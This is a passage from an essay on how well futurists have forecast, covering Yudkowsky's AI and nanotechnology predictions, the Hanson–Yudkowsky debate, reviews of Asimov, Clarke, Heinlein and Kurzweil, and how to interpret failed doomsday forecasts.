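One defender of Yudkowsky compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few high-school students decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. He also thought the old forecast was strikingly similar to the current one about AI. This similarity makes the old forecast more relevant than its age suggests, though it is still a single case.

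Richard Ngo objected that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought nobody could write a similar post about most other people because they had never made any big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but after correcting for that, he still wanted to give Yudkowsky's view of the world a good deal of weight.

Ngo gave the example of a project whose value depends on a few claims that Yudkowsky thinks are 90% likely and everyone else thinks are 10% likely. Someone could halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence and give it 30% of the weight, which yields 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%. The project then looks about twice as valuable as it would if Yudkowsky's view were ignored, which Ngo considered a small difference in such an uncertain field.

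Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that this might suit people looking for new ideas, but that people need the numbers if they have to make decisions now. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. At that probability, work to prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity matters in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the others. For someone who puts doom below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. Shah accepted that the reported figure might be wrong but thought real disagreements of this kind were often far larger than a factor of two.

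Ngo replied that people should not mix numbers from different worldviews. *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022) gives the example of a student deciding whether to apply to a university. With invented figures, suppose one adviser sees a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of being happy there, and another sees the reverse. Both think the chance of getting in and being happy is 9%. Averaging their answers to each question gives 50% and 50%, which makes the combined chance 25%, far above either adviser's estimate. Ngo would instead work out what each worldview recommends, and give each some control over the decisions that matter most under it.

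Shah called this a reasonable method, but pointed out that someone still has to decide how much influence each worldview gets. Cutting one worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves 20% of the budget, so Garfinkel's question about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves still matters.

It is also hard to know how to correct for overconfidence. Ngo's halving was only an illustration, but it would have helped one of Yudkowsky's forecasts and hurt another. He was far too confident about nanotechnology, so halving his 95% for nanotechnology by 2020 to 47.5% would have cut the Brier penalty from 0.90 to 0.23. But he was not confident enough about AI, so halving his 16% for Olympiad gold to 8% would have raised the penalty from 0.71 to 0.85.

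After the debate, Garfinkel posted a comment under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* listing four things he would change in the post. He would either defend his claim about deference properly or drop it, because the post had hardly weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against the reasons to trust him. He would explain that he had formed his impression by reading old papers and mailing lists, and had used the first examples that came to mind. He would clarify that he was criticizing people for being too sure of a fast takeoff in the 2000s, before they had dealt with important objections. And he would qualify the example about coherence arguments or leave it out.

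He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously may have done so out of overconfidence, and may be too attached to the idea to judge it well. This is a good answer to Ngo, because Yudkowsky's originality is a reason to read his arguments but little evidence that his probabilities are accurate.

### Relying on ideas that have already worked

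Hanson advised forecasters to check the concepts behind a forecast. *Test Near, Apply Far* (MinibearRex, 2012) summarises a post in which Hanson urged people not to invent concepts that apply only to distant things, and to use ones that have worked on nearer things. In a comment on *Whence Your Abstractions*, Hanson said that thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics over decades. He would allow new concepts, but wanted people to be less confident when a concept was less tested or when they applied it further from the cases where it had worked.

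Yudkowsky replied that several concepts can fit the same history. Moore's Law could describe how chips improve with each year, each dollar invested, or each hour researchers spend thinking. All three fit the past, but the first and last would give completely different forecasts if the researchers themselves ran on the chips.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn's review of the debate, concluded that Hanson's rule "looks like a pretty good policy", mainly because he had done better on compute and on how improvements spread. Even with this rule, Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several, according to AI Impacts. That forecast can't strictly be scored until the next century, but it already looks badly wrong.

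Drexler based his method, which he called "exploratory engineering", on thoroughly tested physics. Physics can help show whether a machine would work, but it can't be used to predict when someone will discover how to build it, and his dates were wrong for that reason.

A stricter version of the rule does worse than Hanson's, which only calls for more doubt. A 2013 Econlib post agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually, but expressed surprise that he found superintelligence plausible at all, partly because "Observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination." Forecasters who wait for observations will fail to predict the first example of anything. In 2013, for instance, nobody had yet observed a machine winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

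### Writing forecasts that others can score

The pseudonymous writer Jotto complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky talked as if he had an excellent forecasting record when he had nothing anyone could score. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* compares him to a financial pundit who always predicts trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto wanted forecasters to publish their predictions in advance, word them clearly enough for people to agree on the outcome, attach probabilities, and make enough predictions to rule out luck.

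It takes many forecasts to distinguish skill from luck. Someone who guesses by flipping a coin has about a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten yes-or-no questions right, but only about a one in 25,000 chance of getting at least 70 out of 100. Few of the people in this history made even ten forecasts that can be scored.

Yudkowsky had said he kept his numbers to himself because he thought naming particular years harmed clear thinking, and he feared that his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions". He also worried about the effect on people's mental health. He admitted, however, that he behaved like someone who expected powerful AI well before 2050. Jotto replied that forecasters get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that telling people they were doomed, as Yudkowsky already did, was hardly better for their mental health. Jotto gave him credit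 for the bets he did make.

One reader agreed that confident predictions need this kind of evidence, but thought the post was too hard on Yudkowsky because very few people in his community had a real forecasting record and most other communities were worse.

Forecasters who follow clear rules can still be wrong, but their errors are easier to see. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament met all of Jotto's requirements and still gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold. Forecasters can also score well by choosing easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan has an excellent betting record, partly because he seeks out people who have made extreme claims and bets against them. His bets are useful, but they don't show which extreme claims will turn out to be true.

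Ngo also worried that scoring favours people who say little or mostly repeat the average opinion. If everybody defers to people who are also deferring, nobody adds anything new. A forecaster can avoid this by publishing two numbers, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also accounts for other people's views.

### Why reviews of futurists disagree

Larger reviews should give a better idea of how often long-range forecasts come true, but their results range from 3% to 86%.

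In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed the best-known collection of AI predictions, which contained 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it between 15 and 25 years ahead, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. This suggests that many people were choosing dates close enough to be exciting but too far off to embarrass them soon. Even if people habitually say "twenty years", they may sometimes be right. Those who said it in 2010 were predicting human-level AI in 2030, which is still possible.

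Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of people who had not become famous for being right. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) covers three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The research group Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend pointed to it). The table covers predictions at least thirty years ahead. The fifth column shows the recalculated results when ambiguous predictions are counted as misses.

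| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, counting ambiguous as misses | Correct, leaving ambiguous out | Correct among hard predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 35% | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 40% | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 28% | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected much ground traffic to float a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor, and called the overall record "fine", though he admitted that there was no clear benchmark. He had a reason to care about the answer, since he was defending the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he thought that even Asimov's hit rate would be enough to take the idea seriously.

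His readers found problems with the scoring. After a complaint, Arb changed Heinlein's prediction that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft over a whole continent from correct to ambiguous. The person who collected the data agreed that most of the entries were very far from having clear answers. Another reader suspected that the sample was less neutral than it looked, because a writer whose imagined future soon seemed ridiculous might never have become one of the "Big Three".

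A much harsher review started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3%, Kurzweil's at 7% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon's at 10%. The reviewer blamed their habit of applying one big idea to every subject without learning much about it, and thought people with deep knowledge of a field did better. That comparison is weak, as the reviewer partly admitted, because the reviewer picked the successful forecasters from memory.

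Kurzweil's results show how much depends on the scorer.

| Predictions scored | Result for Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| 147 predictions since the 1990s, as his supporters count them | 86% correct or "essentially correct" |
| His 1999 predictions about 2009 | About as many true as false |
| His 1999 predictions about 2019 | Almost three false for every true one |
| A Wikipedia list cited in support of the 86% | 7% correct |

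The two middle rows come from volunteers' assessments that Karnofsky summarises, and both count "weakly" true and false answers. The drop between them probably reflects the longer time between prediction and outcome. The top and bottom rows differ mostly because one was scored more generously.

Confidence matters as well as accuracy. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 likely innovations in *The Year 2000*. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts later rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" By their ratings, about 45% were accurate. The successes included direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the failures included human hibernation.

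Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser took this to mean that they expected that many to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. If they had given each forecast a 92.5% chance, their average Brier score would have been about 0.47. Someone who gave each one a 45% chance would have scored a better 0.25. Karnofsky saw the same result as evidence that people can make interesting predictions and get nearly half of them right, even if they are far too sure of themselves.

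Political experts also predicted poorly. *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,000 predictions from 284 experts, who barely beat chance and did worse than simple models that extended recent trends. But the questions they answered were settled within a fairly short time, so the experts' success rate is not comparable with Asimov's.

The most useful pattern in this literature is that forecasters predict some kinds of things better than others. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on personal reading rather than a systematic count, argues that futurists have been fairly good at judging what technology would eventually make possible, but too optimistic about timing and poor at foreseeing how people would use it. A reader gave the example of airships, which people expected to capture cities and sink navies. Airships did fly, but they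 were too fragile and slow to do either.

Drexler fits the pattern well. Researchers can now build with carbon by mechanical force, as he expected, but decades later than his dates required. But the pattern also makes futurists look more accurate than they are, because a claim that something is possible has no deadline. It can be confirmed at any time but almost never refuted. The post's test for undecided cases is whether informed opinion is moving towards the futurist's view. Opinion has moved towards Good's view on thinking machines, but informed opinion can also move towards a view that is wrong.

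### What a missed doomsday proves

According to the "cry wolf" argument, people who have wrongly predicted disaster before do not deserve to be believed. A simple calculation shows how far this is right. Suppose that one alleged danger in ten is real, and that a forecaster warns about 90% of the real ones and 30% of the harmless ones. A warning then raises the chance that a danger is real from 10% to 25%. If repeated false alarms show that the forecaster warns about 60% of the harmless ones, the next warning raises the chance only to 14%. If the forecaster warns about 90% of the harmless ones too, the chance stays at 10%.

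False alarms can make a person's later warnings worthless, but they do not make the danger less likely than it was before the warning. They also count mainly against the person who raised them. Garfinkel pointed out that many experts besides Yudkowsky were very worried about AI, and Yudkowsky's mistakes about nanotechnology are weak evidence about their judgement.

Defenders of a failed forecast often answer that the event is merely late. That excuse becomes less convincing when the predicted date recedes as fast as time passes. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he was saying 2029, so the wait had grown from ten years to thirteen. In forecasts of AI, the wait has become shorter. Vinge allowed up to 37 years in 1993, while the AI Futures Project's update of November 2026 put superhuman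 AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts concern different events.

Another defence is that the warning worked. Computers mostly kept running on 1 January 2000 partly because companies and governments had spent years repairing their software. The ozone layer began to recover after countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. In both cases, we can identify what people did and how it reduced the danger. This is much harder to do for grey goo. Frightening stories may have helped make assemblers unpopular with research funders, but the machines were also extremely difficult to build, and nobody had to stop one.

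Yudkowsky's early career is a strong counterexample to some people's claim that a false alarm about extinction does little harm compared with ignoring a true one. He hurried to build a superintelligence because he feared nanotechnology. If he had succeeded, then by his own later reasoning the precaution might well have killed everyone. Garfinkel raised a similar concern about the present, that someone convinced of imminent doom might do something drastic and harmful.

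The hardest defence to assess is that nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. A record of only failed predictions is therefore weaker evidence against forecasts of extinction than it would be against forecasts of recessions.

Humanity's survival is evidence against predictions of extinction, even though no one could have observed the alternative. If it weren't, someone could predict extinction every year without losing credibility. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed the other outcome, but should still suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, suppose one forecaster gave humanity a 90% chance of dying out by a certain date and another gave it 10%. If people trusted the two equally beforehand and humanity survives past that date, they should now trust the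 second nine times as much as the first.

Some philosophers dispute this way of reasoning about one's own survival. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast can be scored without settling that dispute, because it required somebody to build an assembler first. Nobody did, and many people would have been alive to notice if somebody had.

Bets can get around part of the problem if the sceptic pays first. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped people out by 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which someone who expected to live might also accept, so the bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems.

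A forecast of catastrophe is easier to test if it says what people should see beforehand. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected the economy to look fairly normal until everybody suddenly died, so ordinary years count for little against that forecast. But his 2008 claim that AI could not smoothly surpass very clever people could be proved wrong before any catastrophe.
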